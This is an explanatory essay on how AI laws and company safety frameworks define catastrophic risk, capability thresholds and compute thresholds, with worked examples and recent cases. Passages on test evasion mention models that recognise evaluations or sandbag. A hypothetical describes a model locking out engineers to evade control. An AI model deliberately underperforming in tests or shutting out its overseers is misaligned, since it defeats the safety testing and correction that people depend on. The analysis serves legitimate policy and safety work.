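The result also depends on what else the attacker could have used. SB 1047 excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model. Smaller models were not covered, so their answers counted as such sources. A contributor to *My takes on SB 1047*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argued that this made the exclusion very broad, because smaller models already gave ordinary people access to nearly all existing information. As small models improved, developers of large ones would have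 been responsible for fewer harms.

SB 53 avoids this by counting only sources "other than a foundation model", so textbooks and websites count but other chatbots do not. The information must also be available in a "substantially similar form". If a model assembles a working procedure from forty scattered papers, its developer cannot rely on the exclusion merely because each fact was already published.

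The FRONTIER Act keeps that exclusion but replaces "expert-level assistance" in the weapons clause with "assistance that is not publicly available". The new wording covers a secret detail that falls short of expert help. It may also leave out a good deal, because the clause does not rule out counting help from other foundation models as publicly available. Once one company had released a model that could coach someone in making a weapon, the developer of the next such model could argue that the help was already public.

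A developer could call its own model publicly available if anyone can open an account. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* has a better phrase, "not otherwise publicly available", which suggests that the sponsors meant help available from other sources. Trahan has since revised the bill. The simplest fix would be to add "otherwise" and, as in the exclusion, make the comparison with a source other than a foundation model.

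Koessler and colleagues find the same difficulty in measuring marginal risk, the increase in danger that a model causes. If each company measures the increase against a world that already contains its competitors' models, every company can call its own contribution small. If companies also count the models they expect competitors to release, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. SB 53 prevents this for information that a model provides by making the comparison with a world without foundation models, though it may hold a developer responsible for help that an attacker could easily have found in another chatbot.

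### Three hard cases

If 60 people in different towns died by suicide over a year, each after long conversations with the same chatbot, SB 53 would not add the deaths together, because they are separate incidents. Such conversations also don't fit any of the three routes well. The early RAISE bill would have allowed the deaths to be added up, but it required 100 casualties and conduct that would be a crime if a human did it.

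Legislators have a reason to deal with such deaths elsewhere, since small, old models can also contribute to them and tests for weapons knowledge would not prevent them. But 60 deaths are just as serious when they are spread out, and a developer with millions of users may be the only one able to see the pattern.

**A $900 million outage.** A model that manages a cloud company's network makes a mistake, and thousands of businesses lose a total of $900 million in sales in one day. The loss is below SB 53's $1 billion threshold, but even a loss of $1.1 billion might not count, because the mistake is neither a cyberattack nor theft, and lost sales are not obviously a loss of property. The early RAISE bill's wording, "damages to rights in money or property", fits lost sales better. The case would be different if the model had locked out the engineers trying to stop it, because it would then have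 evaded control.

Even so, the developer should not ignore the outage, because the definition concerns what could happen. A $900 million accident may be good evidence of a risk above $1 billion. If the model locked out the engineers on a quiet Sunday, for example, the same failure on a busy Friday might have cost twice as much.

**Losses spread over many break-ins.** In this hypothetical case, a coding model puts subtle flaws into thousands of products. Over three years, criminals exploit them in hundreds of break-ins that cost $5 billion in total, none above $100 million. No single break-in is large enough to count under SB 53, and people rather than the model carry them out. SB 1047 did count a "series of cyberattacks", but only if a model conducted them or gave precise instructions. If one self-spreading program exploited all the flaws in a single night, the losses would look much more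 like a single incident, though SB 53 does not define "incident".

The single-incident rule has a sensible purpose. The total harm connected with a product grows with its number of users, so if a law added up every injury over several years, a popular and fairly safe model could pass 50 casualties while an obscure and dangerous one did not. A legislature that wanted to cover harm that builds up slowly could instead count losses that share one cause within a fixed period, such as a year.

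### Limits on risk in other industries

None of these definitions includes a probability. A legislature could add one by setting a risk threshold. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a rule that cybercriminals' chance of using an AI system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. Other industries have used such limits for decades, and the paper collects several:

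| Activity | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year; broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 per year; acceptable at 1 in 1 million |
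| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in 1 billion per year; acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

At the aviation limit of 1 in 1 billion per hour, a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year would have one such failure every 20 years on average.

The Swiss limits are 100,000 times stricter than the British ones for the same number of deaths, so an AI regulator has no single accepted figure to copy. It would also have to choose which risks to add together. US rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. The US regulator later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same overall. An AI regulator would also have to choose the period a limit covers. Koessler and colleagues note that a limit for the next 12 months might suit a company's business cycle but fail to cover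 a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

For risks between the two British nuclear figures, many industries apply the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") rule. The operator must keep reducing the risk until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth.

The FRONTIER Act instead considers safeguards adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model brings benefits of $50 billion a year and has a 1-in-100 yearly chance of enabling an attack that kills 100,000 people. If a regulator values each life at $10 million, the expected loss is $10 billion a year, so the model passes, although it causes 1,000 deaths a year on average. It would pass even if the developer had refused to add a $1 million safeguard that would halve the danger, whereas ALARP would require the safeguard.

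AI does not yet have established numerical limits on risk. Koessler and colleagues mention a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon, but only as an example of a risk a company might be accepting. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum still considered risk thresholds hard to put into practice. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act require large developers to describe the thresholds they use, but let them choose the values. The EU's AI Act uses a separate concept, "systemic risk", and requires attention to probability and severity.

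### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues do not want a company to decide on a release simply by comparing one estimated probability with a limit. They propose using the risk threshold mainly to help choose capability thresholds, which testers can check more reliably. The method has three steps:

1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Build a risk model, which maps the ways in which a capability could lead to harm.
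3. Find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.

Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. A regulator decides that a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. Analysts expect ten groups to attempt one each year, each with a 1-in-1-million chance of success without the model. If the model raises each group's chance to *p*, the added risk is approximately

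*10 × (p − 0.000001)*

This equals the limit when *p* is 0.000011, or about 1 in 91,000. The capability threshold is therefore the skill level at which the model makes each group eleven times as likely to succeed. The developer would need tests to detect when a model has reached that level.

If safeguards such as filters and account checks stop nine of the ten groups from getting any help, the model can make the remaining group about 101 times as likely to succeed before the added risk reaches the limit.

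The paper lists several advantages of starting from risk. A regulator can measure biological and cyber dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and so avoid being strict about one and lax about the other. A limit set in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after an expensive training run, that whatever risk it found is acceptable. A company that considers only whether a capability could cause harm may set its threshold too low, since attackers may lack access to the model or society may have built up its defences.

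### Whether anyone can estimate the probabilities

The main objection is that the inputs are guesses. In the example above, if 100 groups rather than ten are trying, the model reaches the limit as soon as it doubles each group's chance. Probably nobody outside the intelligence services knows which number is closer, and perhaps nobody inside them does. The Frontier Model Forum points out that aviation regulators have plenty of data and understand how aircraft fail, while AI developers have little historical data and may face new kinds of failure.

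Koessler and colleagues accept most of this. They add that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments know more about hostile groups and society's weak points. A hard limit would also tempt companies to produce low estimates.

The paper responds that companies already accept some risk whenever they release a model, whether or not they write it down. Estimates can also improve. Assessors can record near misses and small incidents, and a company can split a biological attack into stages, such as getting the materials and releasing the agent, and ask a different expert about each. Regulators can bring in outside assessors or make their own estimates. The paper proposes that risk estimates inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates are more reliable. For example, a company could be required to notify its board or run more tests if the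 estimate is high.

An estimate with visible assumptions is useful because critics can object to the number of groups or the success rate, which is harder when a company says only that a risk is low. But this does not justify a statute that makes a figure such as 1 in 10,000 a condition of release, because a company and its regulator could honestly produce estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred. The state laws avoid false precision by using the word "material", but they leave each developer to decide, at least at first, how small a chance of 51 deaths it may disregard.

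## Levels of dangerous capability

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which extra duties or safeguards begin. It is the most direct way to sort models, because testers look at what a model can do instead of how much computing went into it or how rich its developer is. It is also easier to check than a risk threshold, because testers don't need to know how many groups want to make a weapon.

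AI companies have set such thresholds for themselves since 2023. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had reached its highest level for cyberattacks, and in November Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Neither company found it easy to tell when it had reached its threshold.

### Capability, uplift and remaining risk

A model's capability is what it can do in a test, with any refusals removed or overcome. Uplift is how much the model adds to what a person could do with other tools. The remaining risk is the danger left after the developer adds safeguards.

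These measures can rank two models differently. Suppose model A does better on written questions about microbiology, but most of what it knows is in textbooks. Model B knows less theory but is better at working out why an experiment failed, which is where beginners get stuck. A's developer has published the weights. B runs only on its developer's servers, behind filters that stop 95% of harmful requests. All the numbers here are invented:

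| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on written test | 90% | 70% |
| Beginners who succeed with a search engine alone | 10% | 10% |
| Beginners who succeed with the model, no safeguards | 15% | 25% |
| Uplift | 5 points | 15 points |
| Harmful requests that get past safeguards | 100% | 5% |
| Uplift that remains | 5 points | 0.75 points |

Model A scores higher than model B on the written test. B gives three times as much uplift as A, but A leaves more than six times as much risk as B.

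If someone stole B's weights, the filters would no longer apply and the figure in the last row would rise to 15 points. Lawmakers therefore have good reason to measure models without their safeguards when deciding which ones a law should cover. If coverage depended on the remaining risk, a developer with excellent filters could fall outside the law and would then have no legal duty to keep the filters. The remaining risk is a better measure for deciding later whether the developer has done enough to release the model.

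### The levels in force in late 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for each danger the company tracks. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised a revision, but the tests listed in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November still refer to High and Critical.

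| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Known weapons: significant help for people with basic technical training. New weapons: the model can stand in for one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Meaningful help that enables a novice to create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering of a biological threat without human help when connected to equipment |
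| Cyberattack | No threshold | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of practically important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
| Automated AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |

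Anthropic has a further threshold for AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out serious sabotage. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels." According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind adopted a broadly similar framework within months of Anthropic's.

These lists include automated research, although it harms nobody directly. The companies worry that AI systems that speed up AI research could bring the other dangers before anyone can test for them or prepare defences.

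At OpenAI, a model that reaches the High level for biology needs security against theft, and safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it. A model that reaches High for cyberattack also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. A model that reaches High for self-improvement needs only the security against theft. At the Critical level, safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release, and the company has committed to halting further development until it has worked out what those safeguards should be.

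Anthropic's plans are less strict about stopping. For known weapons, it maintains filters, access controls, a bounty for finding jailbreaks, and security against theft. For new weapons, it extends those protections to more kinds of request. At the research threshold, it commits to ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development, and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. It also commits to an outside review if it redacts important parts of its risk report.

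Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, yet the company restricted its latest models in 2026 because of their skill at cyber offence. A company can act on a danger without setting a threshold for it, but outsiders then have no published standard to hold it to.

The levels also start at much larger harms than the state laws do. OpenAI's levels are meant for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while California's SB 53 starts at 51 casualties or just over $1 billion. A model could fall below all of OpenAI's levels and still pose a catastrophic risk under California law. Anthropic also defines "catastrophic risk" in its own way and addresses SB 53 in separate documents.

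Both companies measure some capabilities against the technology of a fixed year. OpenAI compares help to novices with what the tools of 2021 offered, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses a baseline world where the best AI models are those of 2023. A company therefore can't cite its competitors' latest chatbots to argue that its own model adds little danger. The same is true under SB 53's exclusion for public information. These comparisons get harder to test each year, though, because volunteers in the control group have to work without tools that everyone else now uses.

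### How Anthropic gave up fixed safety levels

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, was a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, the company had to apply a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The company described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely blank. As late as version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

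In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models. The main change for users was the addition of classifiers, smaller AI systems that scan requests and answers for material about chemical and biological weapons. The company later judged the cost reasonable.

Version 3 replaced this system in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) wrote that pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution, but it found that its own doubts made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to do the same.

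Under the new version, a developer whose model reaches a capability threshold should make a strong argument for safety instead of following a list of controls. For known weapons, it should show that neither using the model nor stealing its weights would make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument.

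Anthropic also changed what it promises to do by itself, and now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow alone. It traced the change partly to the same ambiguity, which had weakened the public case for strict measures. It also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and said that a single company would find some requirements at the higher levels very hard to meet. In the policy itself, Anthropic stresses that if a careful developer stops while its competitors continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development. It now commits to delay mainly when it is clearly ahead of its competitors or when all of them have strong safety measures.

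The argument about competition supports a legal threshold because a law would also bind competitors within the legislature's jurisdiction. Anthropic itself says it would probably be best for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers. But a statute would not make the tests clearer.

Even the wording of the thresholds has been unstable. The February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defined the threshold for new weapons by harm "far beyond" that of COVID-19. By July, harm comparable to COVID-19 was enough, but the model had to be able to replace a scarce specialist. The research threshold changed twice. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant twice the progress, not twice the productivity of each researcher. In July, it excluded cases where AI only offsets a slowdown elsewhere and the overall pace stays constant. A legislature usually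 can't revise a definition twice in five months.

### Measuring uplift in biology

Researchers usually measure uplift with a controlled trial. They recruit people with little laboratory experience and randomly assign them to two groups, one that uses the model and one that uses only a search engine. Both groups attempt the same harmless tasks, which require skills similar to those needed to make a weapon. Assessors score the results without knowing which group each participant was in. Random assignment matters because volunteers who chose to use the model might be better with computers.

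Wet-lab trials, in which people handle real cells and chemicals, test practical skills that a written exam misses. But a trial can take months, compared with an afternoon for an exam, and more powerful models are available by the time it finishes. Anthropic supported an extensive trial and found the results ambiguous.

Small samples also make results ambiguous. Suppose that each group has 100 people, and that five succeed with the search engine and ten with the model. The success rate is twice as high with the model, but even if the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap of five or more in over a fifth of such trials. The usual 95% confidence interval for the model's effect runs from a decrease of about 2 percentage points in the success rate to an increase of about 12. The researchers would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true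 rise from 5% to 10%.

A trial of ordinary size can miss a doubling of risk. The problem is worst for difficult tasks, where few people succeed with or without help, and these tasks matter most for mass-casualty weapons. A result of "no significant difference" should not count in law as proof that a model gives no uplift.

### The cyber assessment of Astra

Cyber tests give quicker results because a tester can run an attack against an isolated copy of a system and see whether it works. It is difficult to judge from those results whether a model meets a threshold defined with words such as "many" and "hardened".

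In early August 2026, OpenAI spent several days testing a model called Astra internally and consulted experts. It then announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High. Without waiting for a firmer result, OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and set up monitoring of the model's actions and written reasoning. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks.

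After more tests, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Days later, the company released it to some organisations. ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026) reported that this version was limited to defensive uses and that OpenAI would give people who defend systems access to the advanced functions in stages.

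The case shows that a threshold can work while the evidence is incomplete, and that a very capable model can be released with some of its abilities withheld. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the first tests, chose the safeguards and decided they were good enough, all in about four weeks. Other companies might have been less cautious in August, and the framework would not have let an outsider overrule them.

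### A dispute over a factor of two

Anthropic's research threshold looks more exact because it contains a number. Progress must be twice as fast as it would be without significant AI contributions, and twice as fast as the best sustained pace seen before such contributions. In Anthropic's example, compute and better algorithms normally make training nine times as effective each year, so twice the pace means two years of progress in one, which makes training 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective.

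METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October 2026 and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that much of the speedup came from AI's help (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

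That finding did not settle whether the company had met the threshold. In August, Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in Anthropic's private report. In the nine-times example, that would mean a gain of about 76 times a year, compared with 81 at a factor of two. The difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate.

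METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of that date was low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed it. Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee who did not work on the study, concluded from the public evidence that the threshold appeared to have been crossed (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

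On 10 November Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones, which the policy allows. Acting on a forecast makes sense here because evidence of faster progress arrives after the research that caused it. But outsiders have little to check a forecast against. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that the evidence could speed up other developers.

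Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so it seems the public could learn of it only from a document written for investors. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. The company's plan for the research threshold does not itself require such a pause.

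### Writing a capability threshold into law

SB 53 contains a rough capability test, since its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a weapon. But the law covers models based on their training compute. A legislature could instead cover any model that significantly helps a person with an undergraduate science degree to make a mass-casualty weapon. It would then have to specify how to determine whether a model provides that much help.

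Developers are the obvious choice to run the tests, because they have the model before release and can switch off its safeguards. But they have a commercial reason to find nothing, and even developers acting in good faith can test poorly. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low (Anthropic, 2026). The company now aims to match an attacker's effort, and a statute could require the same of all developers. Whether outsiders should repeat or check the tests is a question about audits.

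The law needs a rule for inconclusive test results, because they are likely to be common near any threshold. Requiring the regulator to prove that a model is above the threshold would reward developers for vague tests, while requiring the developer to prove that it is below would sometimes impose heavy duties on harmless models. OpenAI acted on a "cannot rule out" finding, and since 2024 Anthropic has asked its staff for a positive case that a model is far enough from a threshold.

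A reasonable compromise would require stronger evidence for more burdensome measures. If nobody can rule out that a model has a dangerous capability, that could be enough to require better security, monitoring and more tests, which are worth having even if the model turns out to lack the capability. A long ban on release would need stronger evidence, except perhaps for models with open weights. Critics could object that nearly every leading model will soon meet the lower threshold. That may already be true for basic biology, in which case the threshold no longer distinguishes between frontier models, though it would still distinguish them from the thousands of weaker models that fail even the easy tests.

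A test stops being useful when every new model passes it, and its questions may leak into training data, so a statute that named a particular test would soon be out of date. In 2024, Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance, partly because its most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve each of them. Legislators could define the dangerous ability in the statute and let an agency update the tests. They would also need a rule for when to repeat the tests, since a model can improve after its main training. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements.

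A model might recognise an evaluation and behave differently, or it might deliberately do worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may notice evaluations more often, and have stronger hidden abilities, than the company believes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has a section on models that behave strategically in evaluations. The two responses in OpenAI's framework are to find a way of testing that overcomes the sandbagging or to assume a cautious upper limit for the model's true ability.

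Success in a well-run test is much better evidence that a model has a dangerous ability than failure is that it lacks one. A model can't fake a working exploit, whereas a failure may come from poor prompting, too little time or the model holding back. This is another reason not to exempt a developer from its duties because of a single low score.

### Specialised biological models

Some dangerous models are narrow rather than general. Scientists train biological models on genetic sequences, proteins or molecules instead of ordinary text, and use them to predict how a protein folds or to design a new one. The drug-discovery system that proposed 40,000 toxic molecules was a similarly narrow model for chemistry.

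Thresholds based on help to novices fit these models badly. A beginner may not know what to ask for or how to use the resulting sequence, so a trial with novices could find no uplift from a model that would greatly help an expert. The thresholds for new weapons fit better because they concern skilled teams, but they are harder to test, since confirming that a design for a dangerous pathogen works would require making it. Testers can use harmless organisms or compare predictions with published results, but both give only indirect evidence.

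Frontier AI laws don't cover most biological models, which usually need far less compute than a leading chatbot. SB 53 covers only foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set a separate reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, at 10²³ FLOP, a thousand times lower. A lower threshold covers more of the dangerous models, but also many with ordinary uses, such as designing enzymes for washing powder.

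A law could instead specify a dangerous capability, such as the ability to design more dangerous forms of Tier 1 agents under the US select-agent rules. That would exclude most medical and industrial models. Many developers of biological models are university groups with small budgets, so their duties would have to be cheap. These duties might include leaving data on the most dangerous human viruses out of training, or checking who downloads the weights. Chatbot-style refusals would do little to prevent misuse, because a request for a sequence need not reveal its purpose.

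General models may also remove the need for expertise, because a chatbot that can choose a biological tool, run it and explain the output could give a novice much of the benefit that only a specialist had before. Testers should therefore assess general models with such tools connected, as OpenAI's Critical level for biology already implies for laboratory equipment. If a chatbot and a biological tool together cross a threshold that neither crosses alone, the chatbot's developer can usually still watch for misuse and withdraw access, but a university that published the tool may be unable to do either.

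## Training compute as a test

A developer can test a model for dangerous capabilities only once the model exists, and testing may take months. Companies and regulators need to know earlier who must prepare for audits, hire security staff or notify an agency. A developer budgets for compute before a training run starts, so it can predict whether the finished model will exceed a legal threshold. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, lists this as one advantage of measuring compute. Compute is also easy to check, because engineers can estimate it from a few numbers they already have, whereas a trial of biological uplift may need hundreds of volunteers.

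Compute has also tracked capability fairly well. In 2020, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues measured a smooth fall in prediction error as models were scaled up. According to *Scaling laws as governance clocks*, the error was proportional to *N*^−0.076, where *N* is the number of parameters and data is plentiful. Ten times as many parameters would therefore cut the error by about 16%, a slow but predictable improvement. Prediction error is very different from skill at making weapons, so a law based on compute uses a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

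### Estimating the total

For most language models, a simple formula gives the approximate training compute:

*C ≈ 6 × N × D*

Here *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

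Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

*6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵*

This model's training compute is well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations but only 36% of the US states' threshold of 10²⁶. Its developer would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens to reach the higher threshold.

In a "mixture of experts" model, each token passes through only part of the network, so *N* counts only the parameters that are active for each token. If our 400-billion-parameter model activated 40 billion per token, its training compute would fall to 3.6 × 10²⁴, below both thresholds.

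Outsiders rarely know *N* and *D* for a commercial model, so they often estimate compute from the hardware. Suppose a company trains on 25,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and keeps them 40% busy. The chips perform 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days and pass 10²⁶ after about 116. An outsider who misjudges the number of chips, their utilisation or the number of days can easily put the model on the wrong side of the 10²⁶ threshold.

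### A placeholder that became law

The figure of 10²⁶ comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order described dangerous foundation models in general terms and told the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting. Until the department did so, companies were to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. No known model had passed that threshold at the time. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that the first to do so was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025.

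California's legislators used the order's placeholder figure in SB 1047 before President Trump revoked the order. They used it again in SB 53, and New York and Illinois also adopted it.

The EU set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the 10²⁶ used in the state laws. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the EU threshold was about half that. In the EU, a model above the threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", though its developer may dispute this, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Under the state laws, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations or fewer is not a frontier model, regardless of its capabilities.

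| Law or bill | Compute line | Other conditions | Who can change the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | More than 10²⁶ | Lower line for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Commerce Department |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | Commission can designate smaller models | European Commission |
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | More than 10²⁶ | Training must also cost over $100 million | A state agency, from 2027 |
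| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Foundation models only | State legislature |

### What counts towards the total

SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Including these later stages matters more than it did in 2023 because developers now put much more work into them.

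In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a problem, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model produces 25 trillion tokens of attempts and then trains on all of them. Producing them takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and training on them takes another 6 × 10²⁵. With the original 3.6 × 10²⁵, the total is 1.16 × 10²⁶, which is above the states' threshold. If the developer left out the compute used to produce the attempts, it would report 9.6 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold. SB 53 probably counts both parts, since it refers to computing for reinforcement learning without separating them, but the definition is not explicit.

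The EU's AI Act counts compute used for activities meant to improve a model before deployment, and a recital gives generating synthetic training data as an example. SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data.

SB 53 also has a gap when two companies work on the same model. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 2 × 10²⁵ of its own. The combined total exceeds the law's compute threshold, so the result is a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute of their own to exceed that threshold, and neither company has. The natural reading is that the model counts as frontier but nobody has a frontier developer's duties for it.

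In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Samar Ansari observes that jurisdictions with compute rules rely on companies to report their own figures and have no independent technical way to verify them. An inspector with access to a company's training logs could probably catch a large understatement, so the weakness is more in current practice than in compute as a measure.

### How many models are above each line

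In May 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, made projections for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It varied its assumptions about how much developers would invest, how many models they would release and how many companies would keep up with the leaders.

| Date | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
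| 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's lower compute threshold by the end of 2028.

Epoch AI's figures leave out models that companies keep secret, and they count a base model and its later variants as one model, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from it. A regulator that counted each variant separately would have a longer list. But the projections depend on outside estimates of compute, which may have been too high for some important models. The current number of models above 10²⁶ could therefore be well above or below 30.

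Supporters of the 10²⁶ threshold have argued that it burdens very few companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicted that only a few companies would be capable of frontier training runs in the coming years, each only once or twice a year. Epoch AI's median projection implies an average of nearly 70 new models above the threshold each year between 2027 and 2030. Most of them would be far from the cutting edge by then, and a regulator that had to study each one closely would need a much larger staff.

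### The same capability for less compute

Developers keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, through better training data, network designs and training methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that this requirement fell by a factor of about six each year. The paper combined the results of many tests to place models on a single scale of general capability, even models with no tests in common. It then compared how much compute developers needed to reach the same point on the scale in different years.

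If that rate had held since October 2023, a capability that then took 10²⁶ operations would have needed:

- 1.7 × 10²⁵ in October 2024
- 2.8 × 10²⁴ in October 2025
- 4.6 × 10²³ in October 2026

The compute needed for this capability would have fallen below the EU's threshold in about 15 months. The sixfold figure is an average and quite uncertain, and efficiency may improve faster for some skills than for others. But even at a factor of three a year, the capability would now require only 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Increasingly capable models therefore fall below a fixed threshold over time.

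A developer can also use distillation, which means training a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". Training a student with 70 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, even if the teacher took a hundred times as many. The states' definition does not count the teacher's training toward the student's total.

The EU narrows this gap in some cases by counting the compute used to generate synthetic data. If a teacher with 400 billion active parameters generated all 10 trillion of the student's training tokens, that would add 8 × 10²⁴ operations and bring the student's total to 1.2 × 10²⁵, just above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. But a developer that distils a competitor's model may not know how large the teacher is, and so could not calculate this total accurately. Distillation is limited because it needs a stronger model to copy from, and students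 usually lose some of the teacher's ability.

A model can do better on hard problems, without any more training compute, if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. If a model finds a working attack on a computer system in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, 60 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. The attacker can tell which one worked by trying them. Repeated attempts help much less with a biological weapon, because an attacker can't easily test 60 different laboratory procedures.

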